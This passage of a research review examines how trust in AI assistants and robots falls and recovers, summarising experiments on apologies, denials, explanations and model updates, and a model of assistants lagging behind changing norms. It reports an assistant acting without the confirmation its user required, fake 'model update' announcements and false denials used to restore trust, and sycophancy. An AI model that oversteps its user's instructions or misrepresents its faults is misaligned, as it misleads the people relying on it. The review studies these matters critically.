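The standard experiment measures trust at four points, which are before a violation, after it, after an attempted repair, and some time later. A control group experiences the same violation but no attempted repair. Suppose the assistant reads out an entry that Maria marked as private, and the office has never accepted reading out private entries. Half the staff, chosen at random, then receive an apology, and the other half receive an unrelated message of the same length. The figures below are invented and show average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

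| Phase | Apology | No apology |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| After the violation | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| After the message | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Follow-up four weeks later | 4.4 | 4.3 |

Trust rose by 1.2 points in the group that received an apology and by 0.6 points in the control group, so the apology's immediate effect was 0.6 points. By the follow-up, that effect had shrunk to 0.1 points. Without the control group, the researcher would have doubled the estimate of the immediate effect and missed that the apology mostly sped up a recovery that was happening anyway.

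Both groups must answer the same questions about trust at the same times, since answering them may itself affect trust. A third group that experiences no violation would show whether trust was changing for other reasons, such as the assistant losing its novelty. Comparing an apology with an explanation or a promise requires a separate group for each.

### Three ways to describe recovery

Let B be trust before the violation, V trust just after it, and R trust at a later measurement. Researchers can then report three outcomes:

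- **Share of lost trust regained:** (R − V) / (B − V)
- **Time to a set fraction of baseline:** how long it takes until R is at least, say, 80% of B
- **Remaining gap:** B − R

At the follow-up, the apology group had regained 1.0 of the 1.8 points it lost (56%) and was still 0.8 points below its baseline. The control group had regained 50% and was 0.9 points below. The groups differed more in how quickly they recovered. The apology group passed 80% of the 5.2 baseline, or 4.16, straight away, while the control group passed it at some point in the following four weeks. More frequent measurements would show when the control group reached that level.

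Each outcome can mislead on its own. A group that loses 0.2 points and regains 0.1 has recovered the same share of its lost trust, half, as a group that loses 4 and regains 2. The share is also undefined for anyone whose trust did not fall, so it is better to calculate it from group averages than to average individual shares. The recovery time depends on where the scale starts. Since the lowest possible rating here is 1, the researcher could instead require 80% of the distance from 1 to 5.2, a threshold of 4.36. The control group would still be below that after four weeks. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results.

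### A construction robot that failed twice

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) followed trust through two cycles of success, failure and apology. Thirty students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm and a small screen. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. The robot showed a happy face when it succeeded, and after a scripted failure it showed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance. At each stage, participants completed the 14-item scale listed in the table of questionnaires. Their average trust before any contact with the robot was 65.3 out of 100.

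| | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a short pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |

For the first task, the share of lost trust regained after the apology was:

(65.6 − 57.0) / (76.5 − 57.0) = 8.6 / 19.5 ≈ 44%

The same calculation gives 7.7 / 20.1, or 38%, for the second task. After the pause, the remaining gaps were 11.3 and 13.2 points.

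These results depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Measured against the 65.3 from before any contact, trust had recovered completely after the first apology. Participants trusted the robot as much as they had at first, but had lost the trust they gained when it succeeded. Both baselines are valid, so the same participants' trust could be reported as a "full recovery" or a 44% recovery.

The percentages also don't show how well the apology worked, because every participant received one. It is unclear why recovery was weaker in the counting task. Naderi and colleagues report randomising the order of the tasks, but they also describe the counting task as the later one, so the cause could be the task itself or the robot's earlier failure.

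Ratings of the robot's warmth and communication recovered strongly after the first apology, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. Several of the 14 items are about whether the robot is friendly, pleasant or communicative, and a polite apology can raise those scores without making anyone more willing to depend on the robot. When Naderi and colleagues asked whether participants would give the robot another chance at a similar task, 90% agreed after one failure but only 63% after two. Average trust at the end of the two tasks differed by just 4.2 points, so this drop in willingness would have been hard to detect from the trust scale alone.

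### An assistant that acted without asking

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that did the work correctly but ignored how much freedom the user had given them. The 30 participants were 24 students and 6 professionals, all familiar with large language models. They read four records of an AI assistant's work over a simulated week, covering study sessions, grocery shopping, deliveries and preparations for a workshop.

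In one record, a user taking a language class tells the assistant to always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. The assistant asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session in a free slot without asking and then reports what it has done. In other records, the user wants the assistant to act on its own, so asking for permission goes against the user's wishes.

For each of days 2, 4 and 7, participants read everything up to that day and then gave two ratings from 1 to 5. They rated how much they would trust the assistant if they were the user, and how appropriate it was for the assistant to ask first, or to go ahead, on that occasion. The table shows how trust changed from one rating to the next.

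| Assistant's behaviour | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Followed the user's preference, then went against it | −1.86 |
| Went against it, then followed it | +1.27 |
| Followed it both times | +0.17 |
| Went against it both times | −0.44 |

When the assistant followed the preference on day 2, went against it on day 4 and followed it again on day 7, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43 on a five-point scale. If trust fell by the average 1.86 points in between, participants regained about 46% of what they had lost. Yet they rated the assistant's last action 4.71 for appropriateness. One participant said the assistant had handled the task well this time, but "there is no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior".

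Oh and colleagues conclude that trust can be easier to lose than to rebuild. But people who simply judged the assistant by its record would also regain only part of their trust. It had followed the user's preference every time by day 2, half the time by day 4 and two-thirds of the time by day 7. Someone whose trust matched that record would have regained only a third of the loss by day 7. Longer histories would help show whether people keep penalising an old violation more than the record justifies.

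The gap between 4.71 and 3.43 shows why researchers need to measure acceptability and trust separately. The appropriateness rating was about one action, while the trust rating also reflected what the assistant had done before and might do next. If the office assistant starts saying only that Maria is away until three, staff may immediately rate the new answer as fully acceptable but still keep their medical appointments out of the calendar. A researcher with only the acceptability ratings would conclude that the problem was over.

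The evidence for this gap comes from a small study, and probably from only some of its participants, because thirty whole-number ratings cannot average 4.71. If each person rated this sequence once, the three averages are possible together only with 7, 14, 21 or 28 people. The survey page also reminded participants of their earlier trust rating, which may have encouraged them to report a change.

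Participants read about the week in under an hour and imagined being the user, with nothing of their own at stake. The study therefore measured how much people expect they would trust the assistant, not whether they would make themselves vulnerable to it after it had ignored their instructions. The assistant broke a single user's personal instructions, which stayed the same all week, and no group's norm changed.

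## Repairing trust after a decision people reject

An assistant that goes back to behaving acceptably may regain only part of the trust it lost, as the study of proactive assistants found. Designers therefore often have a system respond to its failure, for example by apologising or explaining what went wrong. Whether this helps seems to depend on whether people think the system lacked skill or made a choice they find wrong. Most experiments have tested only failures of skill.

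### Five repairs

Researchers have mainly studied apologies, denials, explanations and promises as ways to repair trust. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) added a fifth, announcing an update to the AI model. Suppose the office assistant reads aloud an entry that Maria marked as private. The table shows what it could say next.

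| Repair | Example | How it is supposed to work |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I read out Maria's private entry. It was my fault." | Regret and acceptance of responsibility suggest that the system will act differently. |
| Denial | "I did not read out a private entry." | If the system was not at fault, people have no reason to trust it less. |
| Explanation | "The private mark did not reach me when the calendars synchronised." | People learn the cause and can judge when the failure might happen again. |
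| Promise | "I will not read out private entries again." | It tells people directly what to expect. |
| Model update | "A new version of my software now recognises private entries." | A technical change has removed the cause. |

Harland and colleagues write that apologies can also work through emotion, by reassuring the offended person and restoring their dignity. They connect this affective function mainly with benevolence.

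Research on people offers a reason why denial might help regain trust. In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati describe a 2004 experiment in which participants watched a job interview with an accountant accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly. Participants trusted the accountant more after an apology than after a denial when the accusation was ignorance of the tax code, but the reverse was true when the accusation was deliberate misfiling.

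The usual explanation is that people weigh evidence about skill differently from evidence about integrity. A mathematician who has solved a hard problem can make a mistake in simple addition without losing their reputation, but people remember a student for cheating on a single exam. Admitting dishonesty therefore damages trust much more than admitting a mistake.

The five repairs often overlap. Harland and colleagues list twelve components of an apology, including an explanation, a resolve to improve and an offer to make up for the harm. The "apology" in one experiment may therefore include the "promise" tested in another, which makes their results hard to compare.

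### After a failure of skill

Pareek and colleagues had 300 people work with a simulated AI that identified either shapes or animals in pictures. Some pictures showed familiar things, such as rectangles and dogs, so participants could see when the AI was wrong. Others showed obscure animals or shapes the researchers had invented, so participants had to decide whether to believe the AI. It was right about 80% of the first ten pictures, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, participants saw one of four messages (an apology, a denial, a promise or an announcement of a model update) or no message.

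The table shows the difference in final trust, on a seven-point scale, between each group and the group that saw no message. The figures are derived from the paper's comparisons and adjusted for earlier trust.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Pareek and colleagues report that only the model update differed significantly from no message, and that it raised trust above its starting level. They call the apology substantially effective, but the only significant result they report in its favour is that trust was higher after an apology than after a denial. They conclude that denial backfired, although trust after a denial was not significantly lower than after no message. The apology may have helped and the denial may have done harm, but groups of 30 are too small to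 reliably detect differences of about 0.3 points.

Participants' comments suggest why the messages worked differently. Some gave the AI a second chance because it seemed to regret its mistakes, while one objected that "AI doesn't have feelings to apologise". Several doubted that a promise would lead to any improvement. People who saw the denial had just watched the AI misidentify familiar things, so some thought it was trying to deceive them.

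Explanations also helped in more recent experiments with chatbots. In *Can "AI" Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025), 357 people dealt with a customer service chatbot that misunderstood them or failed to understand them at all. Trust was higher when the chatbot apologized, explained its response, or showed alternatives that would have led to a different outcome than when it attempted no repair. Asking customers questions did not significantly help, perhaps because it left part of the work to them. Overall, human-like and technical repairs did not differ significantly.

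However, stated trust may not fully capture how well a repair works. TU Dortmund describes an experiment in which 261 people used conversational AI agents that suffered a simulated system failure. Human-like repairs and explanations restored stated trust about equally, but more people kept using the system after an explanation. An explanation may give people something to act on, such as a different way to phrase a request, whereas an apology does not.

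Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, followed 294 people through three rounds of financial advice. A single piece of inaccurate advice greatly reduced trust. An explanation afterwards helped restore it, and there was some evidence that trust rose above its original level. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation, probably because they could better judge how bad the advice was and whether the explanation made sense.

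### After a choice people find wrong

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of violation directly. In a game-like military simulation, 44 students, nearly all Dutch, each carried out two missions as a scout. They had to search an area for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible while following a partner that could detect explosives. The partner was a virtual human soldier for half the students and a virtual four-legged robot for the other half. An experimenter in another room controlled the partner, but students with the robot believed it was acting on its own.

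Early in each mission, the partner reported that they had avoided an explosive. Later, another one went off a few metres ahead, which was meant to startle the students but did them no harm. The partner then gave one of two explanations:

- **Error:** It had failed to advise the student correctly, because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive.
- **Choice:** It had advised the quickest route because they were losing time.

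In both cases, the partner acknowledged exposing the student to danger. Each student heard one explanation in the first mission and the other in the second, and the researchers varied the order. Students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 on an 11-item questionnaire after the avoided explosive, after the explosion and after the explanation. The table shows the averages across both types of partner.

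| Explanation and ground of trust | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

All three ratings rose significantly after the error explanation. Benevolence and integrity returned almost to their original levels, while ability regained only 0.6 of the 1.6 points it had lost. After the choice explanation, only ability rose significantly. Integrity barely changed, and benevolence fell another half point.

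The explosion had damaged perceived ability most, perhaps because students assumed that the partner had failed to detect the explosive. They learned from the choice explanation that the partner had instead put speed before their safety. *When Trust Breaks* (Meywirth, Janson and Söllner, 2026), a review of 62 studies, treats how people make sense of a violation as a separate stage from the violator's response, but in this experiment the response changed how students made sense of the event. They did not accept the partner's reason, even though their mission instructions were to be quick.

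Every student received an explanation, so part of the recovery after the error explanation might have happened anyway. That wouldn't easily explain the further fall in benevolence after the choice explanation. However, the two explanations differed in more than the cause they gave. The partner admitted a failure in the error explanation, which made it close to an apology, but defended the decision in the choice explanation. The experiment therefore doesn't show how students would have responded if the partner had admitted making the wrong choice.

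Lower trustworthiness ratings also did not clearly lead students to reject the partner. Students liked it less after the choice explanation, but their willingness to take it on another mission did not differ significantly between the explanations.

### When explaining a choice does help

In *When Robots Say No*, explaining a deliberate choice did restore trust. The 38 participants played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire and came back 30 seconds later. It told half the participants only that it was busy, and the other half that it first had to help someone evacuate the building. Participants rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at intervals.

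| | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The group that received the explanation regained almost all the trust it had lost, while the other group regained about half. The difference at the end was statistically significant.

A second measure, a 20-item trust scale that participants completed before and after the game, gives much weaker evidence that the explanation helped. Scores fell by 6.4 points if the robot had said only that it was busy and by 5.8 points if it had given the explanation. These falls are nearly the same size, but *When Robots Say No* treats them as further evidence for the explanation because only the larger one was statistically significant. The comparison may also make the explanation look more effective than it was, because "I'm busy" is a rather curt reply.

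The two experiments are compatible if repairing trust depends on whether people accept the reason for a choice. Most people would accept a short delay to rescue someone from a burning building, but saving time is a poor reason to lead a teammate towards an explosive. This fits Mayer and colleagues' definition of integrity, which depends on principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. However, the experiments also differed in how serious the danger was, and no single experiment has tested a good and a bad reason for the same choice.

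In the office, the assistant might explain that it read out Maria's private entry because Sam needed an answer quickly. If people think privacy matters more than Sam's convenience, the explanation will confirm that the assistant has the wrong priorities. But they may well accept the explanation if Sam needed to reach Maria because her child had fallen ill.

### Apologies and denials after a deliberate act

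Sebo and colleagues had 82 people play a shooting game against a robot that promised not to immobilise them with a power-up, then did. The robot either said it had pressed the wrong button or cheered. After the round, it either apologised or denied immobilising them. In the next round, participants could immobilise the robot in return. The table shows how many did.

| | Apology | Denial |
|---|---|---|
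| "Wrong button" | 14% | 29% |
| Cheering | 30% | 60% |

Participants therefore retaliated most when the robot denied a deliberate act, although the 2004 experiment with the accountant suggests that denial should work best in that case. Trust ratings at the end of the game fit that experiment better. When the robot had claimed it made a mistake, trust averaged 3.54 out of 7 after an apology and 2.73 after a denial. When it had cheered, trust was slightly but not significantly higher after a denial than after an apology.

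The players probably retaliated partly because the robot's denial was obviously false. They had just heard the robot celebrate, whereas the people watching the accountant did not know whether the accusation was true. If an office assistant keeps a record of what it said, anyone with access to the record could likewise check a denial.

Neither apologies nor denials effectively restored trust in an experiment with 40 teams, each made up of two people and an autonomous teammate. In each of three missions, the teammate did something ethical or unethical and then apologised for it or denied it. Teams with an unethical teammate had less trust in it and in the team as a whole.

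This is the most direct evidence that standard repairs fail after unethical acts, but it does not establish why. The repairs may have failed partly because the unethical acts were repeated, since people have good reason to ignore an apology if the teammate does something unethical again in the next mission. Unethical teammates did not significantly affect the teams' scores, and their teams finished faster, so a manager who looked only at performance would have missed the loss of trust.

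People may also want a different kind of apology after a moral failure. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose among routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots that had shown bias, made something up or got a fact wrong. People generally preferred explanatory apologies, but sometimes favoured empathic ones after bias. Someone insulted by a biased answer may care more about having the insult acknowledged than about its technical cause. However, the apology people prefer may not be the one that restores the most trust.

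### Whether the system should take the blame

There are two opposing views of how people interpret an AI system accepting blame. One is that they see it as a sign of reform, because a system that recognises its fault seems more likely to correct it. The other is that they see it as confirming a permanent defect, because they may believe that a person can learn from a mistake but that a machine's abilities are fixed.

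*Owning Mistakes Sincerely* supports the first view. In this online study, 37 people considered AI agents more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors when the agents sincerely apologised and accepted blame than when they blamed others.

*Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary by the company OwnYourAI of a 2026 research paper with the same title, describes two experiments that support the second view. An AI or a human expert advised participants on either estimating weights, which have a correct answer, or rating attractiveness, which does not. After some accurate advice, the adviser made an obvious error, then apologised in one of several ways or did nothing.

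A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore people's confidence in its advice or their reliance on it, meaning how far they moved their own estimates towards the advice. After an error and an apology, reliance fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert. When people were estimating weights, they relied on the AI more if it blamed outside factors than if it blamed itself, the reverse of the usual result for people who apologise for mistakes.

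However, the AI's explanations differed little between blaming itself and blaming outside factors. When it accepted blame, it said that the tool did not yet support certain features of the image, and when it blamed something else, it said that the information people had given it had not included similar images. Both explanations describe a limitation that would affect future advice about such images. People may have responded to how easy the problem seemed to fix, rather than to who was at fault.

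How human the system seems may help explain the conflict. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* reports an investment game in which 193 people received advice from a human-like or machine-like agent. According to Pareek and colleagues, the human-like agent restored trust better when it blamed itself, while the machine-like agent did so when it blamed something else. People may expect something human-like to learn from its mistakes, as a person would.

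A model update can avoid the dilemma because it implies both that the system was at fault and that the fault is fixed. Pareek and colleagues suggest that their update message worked partly by shifting blame to external factors, such as a faulty algorithm or training data. But people could just as easily see an algorithm as part of the AI. A simpler explanation is that people mind a fault less once they believe it is fixed.

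These studies of blame mostly concern errors, so they provide little evidence about choices people find wrong. *When Robots Say No* cites one relevant experiment, in which a robot departed from a person's directions. Attributing this to outside circumstances restored the most trust, and attributing it to a failure of integrity restored the least. The assistant in the office could truthfully say that a manager had permitted it to read out private entries. This might protect people's trust in the assistant, but it would probably reduce their trust in the manager.

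### Why the results are mixed

*Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022), which predates most of these experiments, found three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it did not and one in which it damaged trust. The type of violation explains some of the variation. Students responded differently when Kox and colleagues changed the apparent cause but kept the event much the same. But the type of violation doesn't fully explain the results, because the firefighting robot regained trust even after a deliberate choice. Kox and colleagues also note that previous studies disagree about whether apologies or denials work better after a violation of integrity.

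The severity of a failure probably also affects how well trust recovers. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites research in which people easily forgave minor failures but regained only part of their trust after serious ones. Severity is hard to separate from the type of violation, because people may consider a choice worse when it endangers someone. An experiment could separate the two by having an assistant reveal either a dental or a psychiatric appointment, and attributing the disclosure to either an error or a deliberate choice.

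The result can also depend on when researchers measure trust. In the firefighting game, the robot explained itself when it refused to help, yet trust fell to a similar level in both groups. The benefit appeared only as the game went on, so if the researchers had stopped measuring right after the refusal, they would have concluded that the explanation hardly helped. People may have needed time to get over their annoyance, or they may have believed the explanation only once the robot came back to help.

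Repeated violations make trust harder to repair. *When Robots Say No* describes an earlier experiment in which a robot kept failing, and no apology, denial, explanation or promise restored trust to its original level. Promises are particularly risky. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which people lost more trust in a robot that promised to improve and failed again than in one that had not responded to its first failure. They also cite a study in which a promise restored more trust than a simple explanation, so a promise may be worth making only if the system can keep it.

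Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed in three of them by freezing, misplacing a piece or failing to grip one. Trust and perceived intelligence fell less when the robot repeated the same failure than when it failed in three different ways. People can at least predict a repeated failure, and several different ones may make the whole robot seem unreliable.

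People also gave higher ratings to a robot that showed it was aware of its failures, even if it said only that something might have gone wrong. The fully aware robot explained the failure, apologised, and corrected misplaced or dropped pieces, so the study can't separate the benefit of the words from that of the correction. All the failures were mechanical or technical, and people might react differently to repeated disregard for someone's wishes. The third time the assistant reads out a private entry, people may be more inclined to see it as proof that it doesn't respect privacy than as a familiar fault.

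Evidence on whether human likeness affects trust repair is inconsistent. The University of Michigan's *Robots who goof* (2021) reports that the best repair for a robot often depends on how human it looks, which fits the result of the investment game. Kox and colleagues found no difference between the soldier and the robot. But students rated the soldier only slightly more human-like than the robot (2.7 versus 2.2 out of 5), and both were characters on a screen. With 22 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.85 standard deviations or more.

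### When trust should stay low

A repair is undesirable if it restores trust that the system has not earned. In a study by Pareek and colleagues, the AI performed equally well in every group during the final phase, but people trusted it more if they had read about a model update. The update was fake, and the researchers added a six-second delay to make it more convincing. A company could use the same message to make customers trust a system that it had not improved.

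All participants saw the AI's accuracy return to 80%, and some said the update restored their trust only because the AI then did better. The experiment therefore doesn't show how long a false announcement would work if the AI didn't improve. A researcher could test this by independently varying whether the company fixes the assistant and whether it announces a fix. The table shows how trust should change if people are judging the assistant well.

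| | The company has fixed the assistant | The company has not fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| It announces a fix | Trust rises quickly. | Trust soon falls back after any initial rise. |
| It announces nothing | Trust rises as people notice the change. | Trust stays low. |

If the announcement raises trust for a long time whether or not the fix is real, it misleads people. The danger is greatest when they cannot easily check the assistant's behaviour. Maria, for example, may never learn what the assistant tells others about her while she is away.

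Some attempts to repair trust are deceptive. Sebo and colleagues warn against having robots deny responsibility for something they did or present a deliberate act as a mistake. This can give people false beliefs about a robot's abilities and intentions, and in the research on the accountant, a false denial that was exposed left people with less trust than an apology would have. OwnYourAI's summary is more permissive, suggesting that an AI might acceptably blame outside factors for its own fault in some situations, such as keeping people calm while they use a high-stakes navigation aid. This justification is weak because people who depend on a navigation aid in danger most need to know that it is faulty.

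An explanation can be useful even if it lowers trust. The students who learned that their partner valued speed over their safety had good reason to think it less benevolent. A repair also doesn't always have to restore trust completely. *When Robots Say No* suggests that teams may need only enough trust to keep working together.

Another objection applies to apologies from AI systems even after someone has fixed the failure. *Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots produce the words of an apology only because they echo what humans say, and that they are probably not the kind of moral agents that can apologise. If so, an apology from the assistant may persuade Maria that something has taken responsibility when nobody has. The manager who gave the assistant access to private entries can apologise to her and remove that access.

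## What happens to trust when norms change and the AI lags behind

Very few published studies, and possibly none, have directly tested what happens to trust when a group's norm changes and an AI system keeps behaving as before. A direct test would have people work with a system, change the norm partway through, and measure their trust before and after the change.

Some studies contain half of such an experiment. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind people used a navigation robot in repeated sessions. They often revised their first opinions as they gained experience, but these were personal preferences, not a norm that a group shared. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020) changes a norm, but only among simulated vehicles, with no human users whose trust could change. While north–south traffic was heavier, east–west vehicles learned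 to stop in a conflict. After the researchers reversed the traffic pattern, those vehicles learned to go instead, in about 6,000 time steps compared with 25,000 for the original norm.

Most of what researchers can say about the question therefore comes from a mathematical model and from experiments on parts of the problem.

### A model of changing values

The model is by three researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people who each have a personal AI assistant while society changes around them. The model represents values as positions in a space, so the distance between two positions measures how much they disagree. Three positions matter:

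- **V** is what the user values now.
- **M** is the assistant's model of what the user values.
- **E**, the environment, is the set of values that would serve the user best under current social conditions.

Suppose the user in the invented office is Sam, and the values concern how much the assistant should say about absent colleagues. V is how much Sam thinks it should say, M is what the assistant has learned about Sam's view, and E is the amount of detail that would now work best for Sam among these colleagues.

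At each step, the assistant moves its model towards the user's current values:

M(next) = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V

The learning rate λ is the share of the gap that the assistant closes in one step. The user's values also move. They drift slightly at random, and they move towards the values of people nearby, towards E as the user learns from experience, and towards M. The pull towards M is α × (M − V). Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they acknowledge this is not the usual meaning. It measures how strongly the assistant influences the user, so a high α doesn't mean the assistant understands the user well.

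The probability that the user relies on the assistant depends on the distance d between V and M:

P(use) = exp(−γ × d²)

If the two agree exactly, the probability is 1. The larger γ is, the faster people abandon an assistant that has misjudged them. Finally, the model calculates utility, meaning how well things go for the user. Utility depends on how close V is to E when users act for themselves, and on how close M is to E when they delegate.

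Tomašev and colleagues assume that agreement builds trust and that trust leads to use, but the model has no separate quantity for trust. Someone who dislikes the office assistant but has to use it would count as trusting it.

To study recovery, they suddenly moved E by 0.8 and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer the more the assistants influenced their users, because each assistant kept pulling its user back towards old values. The delay grew sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. Recovery here refers to users' utility rather than their trust in the assistant, which they may never have lost in this model.

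### The trust trap

In a more extreme simulation, Tomašev and colleagues moved E by 1.5 and followed users for another 120 steps. Users whose assistants had little influence were very poorly adapted to the change at first but soon adjusted. Those with influential assistants stayed poorly adapted but kept using the assistants heavily. The researchers call this a trust trap. Use depends only on whether user and assistant agree, so it stays high even when both are wrong about the world around them.

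The table shows solutions to the model's equations for one user and one assistant after the same shock. The calculations use the paper's default settings (λ = 0.1, γ = 5, and users who close 5% of their gap to E at each step) and leave out random movement.

| Influence of the assistant (α) | Share of the shock still separating user and environment after 120 steps | Lowest probability of use |
|---|---|---|
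| 0 | under 1% | about 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 6% | about 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 37% | about 0.94 |

Use falls most among the users who adapt best, because they move ahead of their assistants and notice the difference. In this model, a temporary loss of trust is a sign that people are keeping up. The word "trap" is a little too strong, because the remaining 37% continues to shrink and the paper includes a proof that such a disturbance always dies out eventually if the environment then stays still.

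Gradual change is even harder to notice. If E moves steadily by 0.002 per step, a user with the default α of 0.1 ends up 0.08 behind it, twice as far as a user the assistant doesn't influence. But the assistant is only 0.02 behind the user, so the probability of use stays at 99.8%.

In the office, Sam could be in a trust trap. Sam and the assistant may both still see nothing wrong with announcing medical appointments, while most colleagues now object. A trust survey would miss this problem if it covered only the people who ask the assistant questions.

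### A worked case

A simpler case shows how quickly use returns once the user's own values have changed. Suppose Sam changes their mind overnight, so that V jumps by 1 and then stays fixed, and let γ be 2. Before the jump, V and M agree and the probability of use is 1. Just afterwards d is 1, and use falls to exp(−2), or 0.14. After t steps, the remaining distance is (1 − λ) multiplied by itself t times, which gives these probabilities of use:

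| Steps after the jump | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Use returns to 0.9 after 14 steps at the slower learning rate and 5 at the faster one. With the paper's default γ of 5, use would fall below 0.01 and take 19 steps to return to 0.9 at the slower rate, or 6 at the faster one. A step has no fixed length, so these figures can't be converted into days or weeks.

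In the paper's simulations, the shock affects E and users' values follow gradually, which gives an assistant time to adjust along with its user. Here the user's mind changes suddenly. That is harder for the assistant to adjust to, but it is closer to what happens when someone in an office learns that an announcement hurt a colleague.

The equations also let the assistant learn just as fast when hardly anyone uses it. This is unrealistic for a system that learns from its conversations, because it would get little information about why people stopped using it. If the learning rate at each step were 0.1 times the current probability of use, getting back to 0.9 would take 33 steps instead of 14.

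People may also misjudge how far apart they and the assistant are. Tomašev and colleagues model sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to express agreement with whatever a user says, by adding an index s, between 0 and 1, which changes the exponent to −γ × (1 − s) × d². Sycophancy would leave the assistant just as outdated but make Sam slower to realise it, so with s at 0.5, use in the worked case would fall only to 0.37.

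### A formula without memory

In all these versions, trust depends only on how well the assistant fits the user now, so a past gap has no effect once it closes. People's trust seems to depend on earlier events too. In the study of proactive assistants by Oh and colleagues, participants rated the assistant's final action highly but still trusted it less than they had at first. In the firefighting experiment in *When Robots Say No*, trust at the end depended on the reason the robot had given for its earlier refusal.

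The worked case can easily be extended to include people's memory of the violation. Suppose the exponent also contains a penalty for the violation that starts at 0.5 and fades by 5% per step (both numbers are invented). Use would then fall to 0.08. It would take 31 steps to return to 0.9 at either learning rate, because by then almost all of the remaining loss comes from the memory. If people forgive slowly, making the assistant learn three times as fast may bring trust back no sooner. Designers would then have more to gain from preventing the violation or helping people get over it.

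Nobody appears to have estimated how much trust an AI assistant loses when it lags behind a change in norms. The loss could be smaller than after an ordinary violation, since people may see that the assistant only did what they used to accept. It could also be larger if they conclude that the assistant will always lag behind changing norms.

### Systems that learn what people want

Experiments support the model's basic assumption that people trust a system more when it acts on their values. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), 24 students at the University of Michigan carried out three simulated missions, each with 40 sites to search for threats. At every site, a recommender advised them whether to send in an armoured robot first. Using the robot protected a soldier's health but took longer, and students differed in how they weighed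 health against time.

Each student worked with three versions of the recommender, without knowing which was which. The non-learner assumed that the student shared its own fixed priorities. The non-adaptive learner estimated the student's priorities from their choices and used them to predict behaviour, but still based its advice on its own priorities. The adaptive learner adopted the student's priorities.

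| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the end of the mission | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Times the student followed the advice, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |

The middle column is the most useful for the office. A system that has learned what people want but doesn't act on it gains almost no trust, so it would not help if the assistant's makers knew about the new norm but left its answers unchanged.

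Adapting did not significantly improve the team's results. According to Bhat and colleagues, students usually had enough information to decide well without advice, and they made similar choices with either recommender. The adaptive recommender may have gained trust largely by recommending what students would have done anyway. This is harmless if their judgement is good, but it can also lead to a trust trap.

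Before the experiment, Bhat and colleagues ran simulations that complicate the DeepMind formula in two ways. Mismatched priorities reduced trust in the recommender much more when threats were common than when they were rare. If this holds for real people, an outdated office assistant could keep everyone's trust through months of dentist's appointments and then lose it over one visit to a psychiatrist. And when the simulated person and the recommender were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low even though their values matched, whereas the DeepMind formula would predict full use. Trust was low because the person judged the advice by what happened, and a precaution looks like wasted time when no threat appears.

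*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report by the same team, found the same pattern with 12 students. The team was still collecting data at the time, so this report should not count as a separate confirmation.

The researchers did nothing to change the students' priorities, so the adaptive recommender had to learn a stable preference, which is easier than detecting that a known preference has changed. Bhat and colleagues cite one study that comes closer to testing such a change, in which people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars continuously adapted their driving style to passengers' changing preferences.

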